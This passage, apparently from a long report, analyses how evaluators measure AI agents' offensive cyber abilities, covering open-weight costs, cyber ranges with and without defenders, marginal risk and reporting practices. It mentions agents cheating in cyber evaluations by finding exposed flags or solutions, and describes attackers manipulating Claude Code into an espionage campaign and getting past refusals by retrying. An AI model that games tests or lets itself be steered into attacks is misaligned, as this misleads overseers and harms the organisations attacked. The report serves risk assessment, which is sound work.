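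The open-weight models were also cheaper. The last column below compares each one with its closed counterpart on tasks that both models solved every time:

| Model | Weights | Range run of 100 million tokens | Cost per task that both models always solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Closed | $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $46 | $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 | Closed | $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open | $1.19 | $0.28 |

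On the tasks it could solve reliably, DeepSeek V4-Pro did the same work as Opus 4.5 for about 1/45 of the price. Its low price is less useful on the range. One Opus run costs as much as 71 DeepSeek runs, but if DeepSeek lacks a skill that a step requires, all 71 will fail at that step. These comparisons use the developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open models through other hosting companies, so its costs may have been different, and an attacker with their own hardware would also have different costs.

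AISI made no special effort to elicit the open-weight models' full abilities and says its results probably understate them slightly. The CyberEvolver experiments suggest that an attacker who modifies the models might get more than a slight improvement. AISI also cautions against using the lag to predict how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the two closed models that made unusually large advances in April 2026.

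Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, narrowed the gap later in July. AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested it shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights, and updated their assessment in August. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the range in one of ten attempts, three months after AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed it in three of ten. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to about 45%.

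The difference was clearer on ExploitBench, where models try to develop exploits for 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The leading models achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 never did. CAISI tested the American models with their system-level safeguards off, so the comparison measures the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer would get from them. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not block any of its attempts.

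### From $36 to a million dollars

Studies of modified agents assume very different attackers. The table brings together the prices that researchers have published, including some from studies of scaffolds:

| Modification | Published price or budget | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt at a cyber task with up to 50 million tokens | About $10 on average | AISI |
| One attempt at "The Last Ones" with up to 100 million tokens | $1.19 to $85 | AISI |
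| A successful attack on a simulated network with Incalmo | Up to $15 in model fees | Singer and colleagues |
| Retries, prompt refinement or light training of a small open-weight model | Less than $36 | Wei and colleagues |
| Writing a scaffold for a hacking competition | 17 to about 500 hours of work | Petrov and Volkov |
| Malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss | A budget of at least $1 million | Wallace and colleagues |

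Wei and colleagues chose a budget that almost any attacker could afford. Because their agent improved without expert help, they argue that even unsophisticated attackers could use such methods. They also had policy in mind, since American courts may consider whether a developer could have foreseen how others would modify its model. A vetoed California bill would also have covered modified versions of a model, up to a set amount of extra training compute.

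At the other extreme, Wallace and colleagues wanted to estimate what the most sophisticated attackers could do with gpt-oss. They expect most catastrophic harm from hacking to come from advanced groups that use AI to expand their existing operations. A million dollars alone would not be enough to repeat their experiment, which also depended on OpenAI's expertise and training system.

Many criminals probably fall between the two. With $36, an attacker could buy three average attempts at AISI's 50-million-token limit, or 30 range runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro, but less than half an Opus run. With $5,000, they could buy 58 Opus runs. No study in the table uses a criminal group's actual budget, and the prices exclude the cost of finding targets, hiding the attack and collecting the money.

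### What each kind of access allows

Attackers can pay only for changes that their access to the model permits. An attacker who has downloaded a model's weights can change anything, including the weights. One who uses a closed model through its developer's interface can still write their own prompts and scaffold, but every request passes through the developer's computers. A fine-tuning service gives an intermediate level of access. The customer supplies training examples, and the developer trains a private version of the model but keeps the weights.

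| Access | Prompts, scaffold and tools | Attempts and compute | Weights | Controls left to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights | Any | As much hardware as the attacker can buy or rent | Any change | None that the attacker cannot avoid |
| Fine-tuning service | Any, subject to filters | Limited by price and quotas | Only the training on offer | Checks on training data, filters, monitoring, bans |
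| Monitored interface | Any, subject to filters | Limited by price and quotas | No change | Filters, monitoring, bans |
| Resold or stolen access | Any, subject to filters | Limited by the reseller or the stolen account | No change | Filters and monitoring, but bans may miss the real user |

AISI points out that once a model's weights are public, the developer cannot monitor copies that run on private systems. Attackers may not need to remove the refusal training themselves, because people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models, as Wallace and colleagues note.

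Filters on a closed model can be a serious obstacle, as they were for GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym. Resold access leaves these filters in place but weakens controls that depend on knowing the customer. The developer sees the reseller's account, and the attacker can switch to another account after a ban. Stealing the weights would be far more serious, because the thief could do everything a user of an open-weight model can.

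### What attackers have done

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a spying campaign that the company had found and stopped. The attackers had manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, into doing 80–90% of the work of breaking in, from studying the targets to preparing stolen data, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). They targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government. Anthropic attributes the campaign with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

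Such a group could presumably have afforded to run an open-weight model on its own computers. Instead it used a closed model under the developer's observation, perhaps because open-weight models were then further behind. This allowed the developer to respond. According to The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*, Anthropic banned the accounts, warned the affected organisations and added new classifiers to detect similar activity.

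A year later, attackers were also using cheaper tools. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (24 November 2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were running ready-made agent frameworks, written for authorised security testing, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, the framework then attracting the most attention.

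The NCSC found that these frameworks work faster and search more thoroughly than human attackers who don't use them, and that they cost little to run at scale. It also found that they exploit only known weaknesses and create a lot of noise, which makes them easy to detect for now.

It is hard to tell how much hacking has increased overall. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 3 November experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. The NCSC's later observation may partly reflect attackers who would have struck anyway and have switched to new tools. The known cases are also a biased sample. A developer can see misuse of its own interface, and defenders notice noisy attacks, but a careful attacker with a private copy of a model may go unnoticed by both.

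CrowdStrike, a security company, tracks dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. Eric Loui, a CrowdStrike analyst, says in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) that older open-weight models in good scaffolds are enough for many of these groups. When a model refuses, the attackers can start again. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker named the target and asked for a way in, without explaining how to look for one. The agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

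### Compute, skill or access?

Compute rarely seems to be the main obstacle to attacking a single valuable target. AISI's example model might need 2.4 billion tokens to reach a 60% success rate, an extrapolation far beyond anything AISI tested, but even that many would cost about $2,000 at Opus prices. Compute matters more to an attacker who wants to try many targets. A thousand range-length runs would cost $85,000 with Opus and $1,190 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

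Low prices can therefore make up for some lack of ability in a model. Albert Ziegler of XBOW, a company that makes AI tools for security testing, told Johnson that cheaper models can now outperform leading ones because users can afford to give them more time. Six months earlier, he said, an open-source model would have got lost in a long, complex task.

Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that skill has traditionally limited attackers. Few people can carry out a sophisticated attack, and they choose the most valuable targets. A software company with 50 employees is therefore fairly safe from expert attackers even if its defences are poor. Irregular calls this "attacker scarcity" and argues that AI is ending it, because models can now do some steps that used to require a specialist. Its example is an expert-level test task in which an agent must find a flaw in an unusual digital-signature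 system and forge signatures.

The attacks seen so far support only part of this argument. The Argentine case suggests that an attacker no longer needs much skill to exploit an ordinary flaw. But the NCSC saw no new weaknesses in use, so its evidence is about the labour AI saves on familiar attacks. The evidence that AI can replace rare expertise still comes mainly from tests. Modifying an agent, for example by writing a good scaffold or retraining a model, also still takes skill, at least until somebody publishes the result.

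Access to the leading closed models matters most for the hardest attacks. Those models achieved full code execution on about half of the 41 browser flaws, while Kimi K3 did so on none. An attacker can't close such a gap just by buying more runs of the weaker model. The trade in illegally resold access also suggests that some attackers want models they can't easily get otherwise. Most of what the NCSC has seen involves known flaws in poorly defended systems, and cheap open-weight models often appear to be good enough for those.

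At the usual lag of 4 to 7 months, open-weight models would have matched April's Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. Kimi K3 was still well short of it in July, and Beam, released in November, completed none of Irregular's longer attack scenarios. A stronger open-weight model may exist by now, but these results suggest that last spring's advances may take longer than usual to reach attackers who depend on downloaded weights.

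## Does a higher test result mean a higher risk in the world?

A model that does better on hard cyber tests probably does raise the risk of real attacks, but nobody can yet say by how much. Testing it with more prompts, scaffolds and budgets doesn't solve this problem, because all the results come from the same simulated targets and leave out the same parts of a real attack. In one recent test, two OpenAI models took over a well-secured simulated network in every run they completed. But nobody was defending that network, and agents did much worse in a study that added active defenders.

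### What most tests leave out

Most tests have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so an agent that scans the whole network and tries hundreds of passwords can get the same score as a careful one. A real company that notices an intruder can block an address, cancel a stolen password or disconnect a machine.

Test networks are also more predictable than real ones. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* describes the usual cyber range as a set of unpatched machines that change only when the attacker does something, which makes the exercise "a puzzle with a fixed solution". In a working company, employees log in and out and administrators install updates, so an open route may close within the day. If an evaluator has planted a route, there is always a way through, which a real intruder can't assume.

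Other omissions make a test harder than a real attack. A small range has fewer forgotten machines and old accounts than a large company, and it has no employees for an agent to trick. Some evaluators also cut the agent off from the internet.

Some evidence suggests that the skills carry over to real systems. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* cites an earlier study in which a team of AI agents tested the security of a university network with 8,000 machines and outperformed nine of ten human participants. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. These cases show that agents can break into poorly protected real systems, but they provide little evidence about well-defended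 ones.

### When a failed attempt warns the target

Extra attempts are one of the cheapest ways to raise a score, but they help much less when failures have consequences. Suppose an agent has a 25% chance of breaking in on each attempt. If nobody notices its failures, five independent attempts give it a 76% chance of succeeding at least once.

Now suppose that half of all failures alert the target, which then shuts the attacker out for good. The attacker gets a second attempt only if the first one fails (a chance of 0.75) and goes unnoticed (0.5). Multiplying these gives 0.375, so the chance of success with up to k attempts is

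0.25 × (1 + 0.375 + 0.375² + … + 0.375^(k−1))

Against a target that notices half of the failures, five attempts give the attacker a 39.7% chance of success, and no number of attempts can give more than 40%. If every failure alerts the target, the chance stays at 25%. An evaluator who reported the 76% from an undefended test would overstate the attacker's chance against the target that notices half of the failures by nearly a factor of two.

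The example assumes that every attempt is equally likely to succeed. In practice, an agent may learn from its failures, and a defender may study a failed attempt and fix the flaw it tried to exploit. Such fixes matter less to an attacker who moves on to another victim after each failure, though he may first need a new address or another stolen account.

### "Zero Energy"

AISI's "Zero Energy" range, whose results it published on 1 December 2026, is more realistic than its earlier ranges in some of these respects. It simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range. Constantin reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and that the NCSC reviewed the design. It has stronger security controls than "The Last Ones", and AISI planted no route through it, so the agents had to find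 their own.

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on it, along with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July that never solved it. Constantin and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) give the details:

| Model | Result | Median time to solve | Median cost to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
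| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault ended a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, less than a third of that model's median.

GPT-6.2 Astra solved this network in all twelve runs, which is compatible with a true success rate of 74% or more, so it can solve this network reliably. The runs don't show how often it would succeed on other networks. However, according to Thesis9, AISI saw both Astra models form hypotheses, test them and build their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. This is some reason to expect GPT-6.2 Astra to do well on other networks too.

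The change from 0% to 100% success probably exaggerates the improvement. To solve a range, an agent has to get past every obstacle, so a model that becomes somewhat better at the hardest one can go from always failing to always succeeding. Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra and found large but less extreme gains. The average success rate on its long attack scenarios rose from 27% to 59%. On real software and hardware, success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, Elite.

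AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the results apply to an attacker who has got round them. AISI says the results do not reflect performance in public use. OpenAI says it released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the version AISI tested.

The range had automated security controls but no team watching for intruders and responding to them. The test therefore can't show whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or do serious damage in a live network. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search.

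A mistake in the set-up also helped the models by giving them more initial access to the internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no login details. AISI treats this as the position of an attacker who already has a foothold. The result is therefore good evidence that the models can take over a hardened network from the inside, but weak evidence that they can break in from the internet. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

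Thesis9 reports that AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a reasonable description of what the models can do in an undefended network like this one. AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. But the results are not a floor for attacks on a company whose security staff fight back.

### The same networks with a defender

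To test the effect of active defense, *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* first ran an attacking agent against several simulated networks, then repeated some of the attacks with defending agents in the same network. The defenders closed weaknesses, watched for intrusions and responded to them during the attack. In one arrangement, a single defender operated at a critical point in the network. In another, each machine had its own defender, and in a third, one defender had full control of every machine.

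The best of these defences reduced the attacker's success from 100% to zero on networks of 6 and 30 machines. In a military intelligence scenario, the attacker took over all 16 machines when they were undefended and none when they were defended. On a simulated company network, the attacker still got in, but progressed about a third as fast and took over 45% fewer machines.

The outcome depended heavily on how well the defender worked. A smaller model defending the company network detected the attacker ten times faster than Claude Opus 4.6 did, but it never replaced the stolen login details, and it locked itself out. The attacker gained control of 11 of the 13 machines, the same number as with no defender.

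These results are good evidence that scores from undefended ranges can greatly overestimate success against an active defence. They are weaker evidence of how large the difference would be in practice. The study used only a few networks, and most of its researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the smaller defending model. The defenders were also active from the start and could reconfigure machines immediately, while a real company has to keep its services running. The study predates both Astra models, so it doesn't show whether such defenders could stop them.

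*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* argues that defenders will keep pace because both sides benefit when models improve. But Martin reports that Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and that attacks will probably increase as automated defences struggle to keep up. Both may be right, since a defence that works in a simulation helps only the organisations that can run it.

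### Longer attacks

Even without defenders, an agent that can take over one machine may not be able to move on to the next. In *RangeFactory*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a large set of tests to measure this. They took 239 environments, each with one real, known vulnerability, and had AI agents work out what an attacker could do after exploiting it. Software then linked the environments into networks in which the attacker had to take over three machines in a row.

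The researchers accepted a network only if an agent with instructions for each exploit could complete the whole attack. Of 1,840 candidate networks, 1,148 passed, and together they contain 287 different attack routes. So when an agent fails on one of these networks, the researchers know that a working route existed.

Of the runs that took over the first machine, between 24.5% and 47.0% failed to complete the attack. If the second and third machines were equally difficult, the agents' chance of taking each one would have been about 73% to 87%. At those rates, an agent that had to take ten more machines after the first would succeed only 4% to 25% of the time. In real attacks the chances aren't independent, because an agent can reuse a password or a trick that worked earlier. But the calculation shows why an agent can score high on separate tasks and still have a low chance of completing a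 long attack. The Astra models' record on "Zero Energy" suggests that the strongest models now fail partway through much less often, at least in a network of that size.

### What does a modified model add?

A dangerous ability raises the risk only if attackers didn't already have it. A modified model's marginal risk is the harm attackers could do with it beyond what they could do with their existing tools, skills and other models. If fine-tuning doubles a weak model's score but better models are free to download, the fine-tuned version may add no risk.

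The AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC has described give the argument some support. Martin reports the agency's view that the tools these AI agents use "provide no new capability" to the typical attacker. According to the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to let them work faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale.

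However, speed and scale also cause harm. According to Martin, Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, warned in November that AI lets attackers find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a scale "that was once unimaginable". Even if a tool gives a skilled attacker no new abilities, it may let him attack ten times as many companies and let people without his skills attempt the same attack.

Google DeepMind researchers make a version of this reply in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025). They argue that the main danger is AI making it easier to carry out steps that used to need a lot of time, money or expertise, which they call bottlenecks. For example, finding an unknown software flaw can take an expert months, so only well-resourced groups have been able to carry out some attacks.

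A small improvement at a bottleneck can matter more than a large one elsewhere. Suppose an attack has five steps, and an attacker has a 90% chance of completing each of the first four but a 10% chance of completing the fifth. The whole attack succeeds about 6.6% of the time. Raising the fifth step to 30% triples the overall success rate to 19.7%, while raising one of the others to 100% increases it only to 7.3%. A modification that adds a few percentage points to an average score could therefore be important or almost irrelevant, depending on which tasks the agent can now solve.

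The size of the marginal risk also depends on the comparison. Nearly any capable agent adds something to what attackers could do with no AI, but many modified models add little to what they can already do with Kimi K3. Models that can do what the Astra models did in "Zero Energy" would add a good deal by either comparison if attackers could use them without safeguards. Comparing each new model only with the one before it can also mislead, because ten additions that each seem negligible may still amount to a large one. In December, the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of frontier models changes the risk calculation for all organisations.

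### From test scores to expected damage

Rodriguez and colleagues designed their framework to connect test results to attackers' costs. They studied more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven common types of attack, such as phishing and ransomware. For each type, they looked for bottlenecks and chose tests of the skills needed to get past them. They compare the method to measuring inflation. Evaluators would track how much AI reduces the cost of each attack in a "basket" of typical attacks, and update the basket as attacks change.

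Much of this depends on judgement. The researchers used records of past attacks, but they also asked experts to estimate the relative cost of each stage, and they acknowledge that these estimates are subjective. In their published test, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 challenges, but a success rate does not translate directly into money or working hours saved.

The test showed a possible blind spot in other evaluations. Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded on 40% of attempts at staying hidden and similar skills, but on only 6.25% of attempts at exploiting vulnerabilities, which evaluators test far more often. It is an old model, so these figures are weak evidence about current risk.

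Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, go further and estimate damage in dollars. The project, led by the organisation SaferAI, models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. In simplified form, each model multiplies four factors:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

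In an invented example, 200 groups each make 10 attempts a year, succeed 2% of the time and do $500,000 of damage per success, for a total of $20 million a year. If a better scaffold raised their success rate to 3%, the damage would rise to $30 million. If it also attracted another 200 similar groups, the damage would reach $60 million. A cyber test can help estimate the success rate, but it doesn't measure how many people will decide to attack.

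Murray and colleagues first estimate each factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. They then estimate how the factors change when all the attackers use AI of a given ability, and the difference in damage is the marginal risk. Their inputs vary greatly in quality:

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Attacks and damage without AI | Past incidents, published data and case studies, with an expert review of each model |
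| The AI's ability | Results on Cybench and on BountyBench, a set of 40 real vulnerabilities |
| Difficulty of the benchmark tasks | The fastest human team's time for Cybench; rankings by language models, partly checked by an expert, for BountyBench |
| Effect of that ability on each factor | Estimates by nine experts for one kind of attack, and by language models playing experts more widely, with one human expert reviewing the models' figures |

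The last row, which connects test results to harm, consists entirely of informed guesses. An earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), addressed a smaller version of the same problem. Its participants estimated the chance of success for just one step of an attack on a large company, assuming the attacker could already use the model's full abilities.

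In the later project, the nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. They also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks became harder. The language models tended to predict a smaller effect from AI than the experts did, and were more confident. Neither benchmark includes tasks on social engineering (tricking people into giving access), so the estimates for those steps are based on tests of other skills.

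In the models, the AI of 2025 had already increased the expected damage for seven of the nine kinds of attack. Damage would increase significantly further once AI could reliably do every task in the benchmarks. All four factors contributed, and AI did not consistently help either skilled or unskilled attackers more. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers partly so that other experts could see which estimates they disagree with.

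The leading models have since reached the top of Cybench, the end of the scale where the experts disagreed most. The estimates also depend on how evaluators ran the benchmark, because Murray and colleagues use the hardest task an AI can solve to measure its overall ability. With more attempts or a better scaffold, the same AI may solve a harder task, and the predicted damage will then rise.

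## Should evaluators report a range of configurations instead of one score?

Evaluators should report a range at least for attempts and compute, because one set of long runs can supply results for many budgets at little extra cost. Testing many scaffolds, tools and trained versions of every model is harder to justify. Each one adds to the cost, and the best of many noisy scores is usually too high. Reports from autumn 2026 already include parts of such a range, but some omit limits that readers need to interpret the results.

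### What researchers have proposed

The Princeton study compared several modifications within the same small compute budget. A report based on that idea would plot the agent's success rate against the attacker's spending, with a separate curve for each kind of modification. With the Princeton data, the curve for plain retries would rise quickly and the curve for self-training would hardly rise, a difference that a single score for "the modified agent" would not show.

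McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to report capability as a function of inference compute, state their other choices explicitly, and compare generations of models at equal budgets over a wide range. They argue that both ends of the curve are useful because the high end shows what a well-funded attacker could achieve and the low end shows what people with little money could do.

In its July 2026 post, AISI says it now tests leading models at several budgets. At each one, it reports how hard a task they can solve, which it calls reach, and how consistently they succeed. It also wants to establish "minimum informative budgets", beyond which extra compute no longer lets a model solve harder tasks. For example, the hardest tasks a model can solve might take a person four hours when the model has 10 million tokens, and eight hours when it has either 30 million or 50 million. Its minimum informative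 budget would then be about 30 million tokens. A low score on a smaller budget might only mean that the agent had run out of tokens. Evaluators would probably have to find this budget again for each new model, because newer models tend to keep improving up to larger budgets.

The simplest proposal is for evaluators to state every limit they set on tokens, turns, time and money. Missing limits make budgets hard to compare. When McFadyen and colleagues tried to compare theirs with the usual ones, some published tests gave limits only in turns or hours, so they had to estimate the equivalent number of tokens from their own runs.

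A token budget doesn't specify every choice that can affect the score. In their main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues also capped the reasoning in each reply at 16,000 tokens, and they ran every test both with and without telling the model whether its answers were correct. In writing about a joint exercise by several countries in July 2025, AISI cites an earlier finding that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

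### What reports disclosed in autumn 2026

Developers and institutes now often state whether a model's safeguards were on. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) says its results for GPT-6 Astra on a set of browser flaws apply to Daybreak Blue, a restricted programme for defensive security work, not to the default version. AISI also made clear whether safeguards were on in its "Zero Energy" tests.

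Some results now also cover a range of attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does this for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusal training. It plots how often the model gives no unsafe help in any of n attacks, for different values of n. If a model resists 99% of attacks and the attacks are independent, it would resist all of 100 attacks only about 37% of the time. The 99% average would therefore make the model look much safer than it is against a persistent attacker.

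noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on a company blog, reports that Astra solved 88.0% of tasks on SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering, at the first attempt and 99.2% within four. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 55.9% to 68.7%. The gains are similar in percentage points, but the extra attempts removed 93% of Astra's failures and only 29% of Sol's. It takes both scores to see that most of Astra's failures were apparently bad luck, while many of the tasks Sol failed seem to have been too hard for it.

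Evaluators disclose compute limits less consistently. Irregular reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It doesn't state how many tokens, turns or attempts it allowed, so readers can't tell whether the 86 came from one attempt per challenge or many. It says successful runs were much cheaper than Sol's but gives no amount. Irregular does disclose that it had switched off a protection in one target, a browser, and explains that the model's exploit would not fully compromise that browser in its ordinary configuration.

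The published results for "Zero Energy" are easier to use because they include the number of runs and the median time and cost of a successful run. A reader can use these figures to estimate what a similar attack would cost.

### No list of modifications is complete

An evaluator can test only the modifications that someone has thought of and had time to build. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluators can probably get more out of a model than amateurs can, but may not match a state with large resources and specialised expertise. Evaluators can't easily estimate that gap, because information about state capabilities is classified.

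The highest result in a risk envelope is therefore still a lower bound on what some attackers could achieve in the same test. A single score is also a lower bound, and usually a looser one. Unlike a single score, the envelope shows readers which attackers the evaluator tried to imitate. Results for budgets up to $500 and scaffolds that anyone can download would give a fairly good estimate of what many criminals could achieve, but a poor estimate for an intelligence service.

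The objection still matters because readers can easily mistake the top of a range for a maximum. If an evaluator reports a range of 30% to 60%, a modification that nobody tried could easily produce a score of 80%, just as scores in the CyberEvolver experiments rose again once the models could revise their scaffolds. That score would surprise readers because the range looks like a statistical confidence interval. Evaluators could make this mistake less likely by listing the modifications they left out.

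### Picking the best of many scores

Testing more configurations can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose several configurations are equally good, and each has a 50% chance of solving any of 40 tasks in one run. Some will score above 50% by luck, and an evaluator who reports only the highest score will report a lucky one. The table shows the highest score to expect on average:

| Configurations tested | One run per task | Five runs per task |
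|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 62% | 55% |
| 100 | 70% | 59% |

With 100 configurations and one run per task, the evaluator would report a gain of 20 percentage points from modifications that did nothing. More runs per task reduce this error. The evaluator can remove it by rerunning the best configuration and reporting only the new results, which would average 50% in this example.

New runs on the same tasks don't show whether a configuration would do as well on other tasks. A prompt may do well because it happens to contain advice that suits those 40 tasks, and it will do well on them every time. The evaluator therefore also needs held-out tasks, which play no part in choosing the configuration. The Princeton researchers and OpenAI's gpt-oss team both set tasks aside in this way. Held-out tasks lose their value if evaluators keep checking results on them and adjusting the agent in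 response.

Held-out tasks should also be new to the model. Astra scored 100% on the public version of ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen some of it in training, and built another set from 20 flaws in the same browser engine that had become public more recently. According to noze, Astra scored 39.0% on this set, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 11.5%. The newer flaws may be harder, so the drops can't be attributed to memorisation alone. Of the two sets, only the newer one could have shown whether a modification improved Astra's performance, because its score on the public set was already 100%.

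CAISI found a similar discrepancy in software engineering. Z.AI placed the coding ability of its GLM-5.2 between that of two Claude Opus versions newer than Opus 4.6, "under similar token consumption". But GLM-5.2 scored well below Opus 4.6 on a test that CAISI built itself to avoid tasks the model might have been trained on. Matching token budgets was not enough to make the developer's comparison reliable.

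Cheating makes the selection effect worse. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A scaffold that makes it easier for an agent to find an exposed flag or a published solution may get the highest score and look the most dangerous. Evaluators should therefore check how the highest-scoring configuration succeeded before they report its score.

A high result across many configurations is valid for an attacker who can reset the target and see when an attack has worked, because that attacker can try every configuration and keep the one that succeeds. In the example, at least one of ten configurations would solve a given task 99.9% of the time, but ten attempts with a single configuration would do equally well. Evaluators should therefore label the 99.9% as a result for ten attempts.

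### What a wider test costs

The number of configurations grows quickly. An evaluator with three prompts, four scaffolds and three sets of tools has 36 configurations to test. Five attempts at each of 71 tasks make 355 attempts per configuration, or 12,780 in all. At AISI's average price of about $10 per attempt, that would cost about $128,000 for one model, before any fine-tuning.

Changing one thing at a time is much cheaper. Testing a starting configuration and each of the seven alternatives to its prompt, scaffold and tools would take 2,840 runs and cost about $28,000. This design would miss modifications that work only together, which was partly true of Naptime's tools and extra attempts. Testing the most promising combination as well would cost about $3,600 more and catch some of these cases but not all. These prices exclude the staff time needed to build and check the scaffolds.

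Testing several token budgets adds less to the cost of an evaluation than testing other modifications, because one set of long runs also gives the results for every lower limit. AISI has also released a tool, optstop, that continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. AISI is developing ways to forecast expensive results from cheaper runs, but still lists whether this is possible as an open question.

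Long tasks may still be expensive to test. In AISI's data, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week of work. On MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing programs, one recent model used up to a billion tokens. A run of that size would cost about $850 at the price AISI paid for Claude Opus, so five attempts with each of eight configurations would cost $34,000 for a single task. Testing every configuration on the longest tasks is unrealistic, and evaluators will have to choose the few modifications that seem most likely to matter.

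### Keeping results comparable over time

Evaluators who always use the best available scaffold and the largest budget can't easily tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or a better test. AISI has therefore kept the limit for its series of results at 2.5 million tokens per task. In November 2025, it estimated that time horizons on its cyber tasks were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. The token limit was the same for both estimates, so a larger limit can't have caused the change.

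The low limit also keeps the test hard enough to be useful for longer. Other cyber tests have quickly become too easy. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* that agents built by the security firm Armadin beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks.

However, keeping the token budget fixed across a series of tests can make progress look slower than it is, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. McFadyen and colleagues agree that tests should be comparable, but point out that comparable tests don't necessarily elicit a model's full capability. They propose comparing models over the same wide range of budgets. If an evaluator runs every task up to 50 million tokens, the results up to 2.5 million can continue the old series and the rest can show what that series misses, provided the agent doesn't work differently under the higher limit.

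Scaffolds are more difficult because the best one changes from year to year. An evaluator could test each new model in both the old standard scaffold and the strongest current one. The first result would show progress since the last test, and the second would better indicate the current danger. Results can be compared across documents only if the test has stayed the same. OpenAI warns in the Astra system card that safety test scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable, because its policies, graders and data change.

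### How much detail to publish

A report on which modifications work best could help attackers as well as defenders. A working scaffold or set of prompts could save attackers weeks, and even if evaluators publish only the results, attackers can learn from them where to put their effort.

Evaluators have already had to decide how much to reveal about software flaws. During Irregular's tests, Astra found previously unknown vulnerabilities, including one in a widely used database system. Irregular described them only in general terms because they may still exist in systems in use, and said it was informing those responsible. OpenAI did much the same with two previously unknown flaws that Astra found and used during the test on recent browser vulnerabilities.

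A risk envelope can follow the same principle. Readers need to know the type of modification, its cost, the number of attempts and the resulting scores, but not the prompts or the code. Without those details, outsiders can't repeat the test or check whether the evaluator built the scaffold well. Evaluators could share them privately with a government institute or another trusted tester. Constantin reports that American agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for benchmarking leading models, which might let officials see results too sensitive to publish.

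The risk from publishing is probably small for retries and larger token budgets, since attackers already know about them. It is larger for a new scaffold or training method that gives a big improvement.

### The agents that attacked real people

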